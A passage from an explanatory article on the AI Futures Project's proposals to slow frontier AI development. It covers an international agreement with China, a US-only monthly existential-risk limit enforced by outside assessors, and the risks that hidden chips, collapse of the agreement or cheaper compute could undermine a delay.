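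| A substitute that cuts AI's payoff by 44% | About 4.4 months | Nothing in particular | Whatever each developer chooses |

Alexander thinks Plan A could also go too slowly. The agreement might collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. China might train a dangerous military system on the 1.5% of chips that nobody had found, although the forecasters estimate that gaining a decisive advantage this way would take it more than a decade. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could then no longer enforce the agreement. This last problem, which Shah also worries about, limits how long even a well-run delay can last.

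Because an agreement with China could take years, AI Futures Project has also suggested measures for the United States alone. Its preferred option in *How to pace the US frontier* is a limit on risk, with outside assessors estimating the risk and the government enforcing the limit. The paper's example is a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. A company at that limit would have an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a year and a 70% chance over ten years. The limit would have to be much lower for a long delay to be worth having.

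On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If the forecast is right, governments would have to agree on a slowdown within months, and a substitute that isn't already on sale would come too late.

Plan A doesn't try to make AI less useful. Alexander expects the limited systems to cure diseases and grow the economy by double-digit or even triple-digit percentages each year, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". These benefits would help win over voters, but they would also give companies much to gain by exceeding the limit. Substitutes could reduce that temptation for companies, but would hardly reduce it for a government hiding chips to gain a military advantage.
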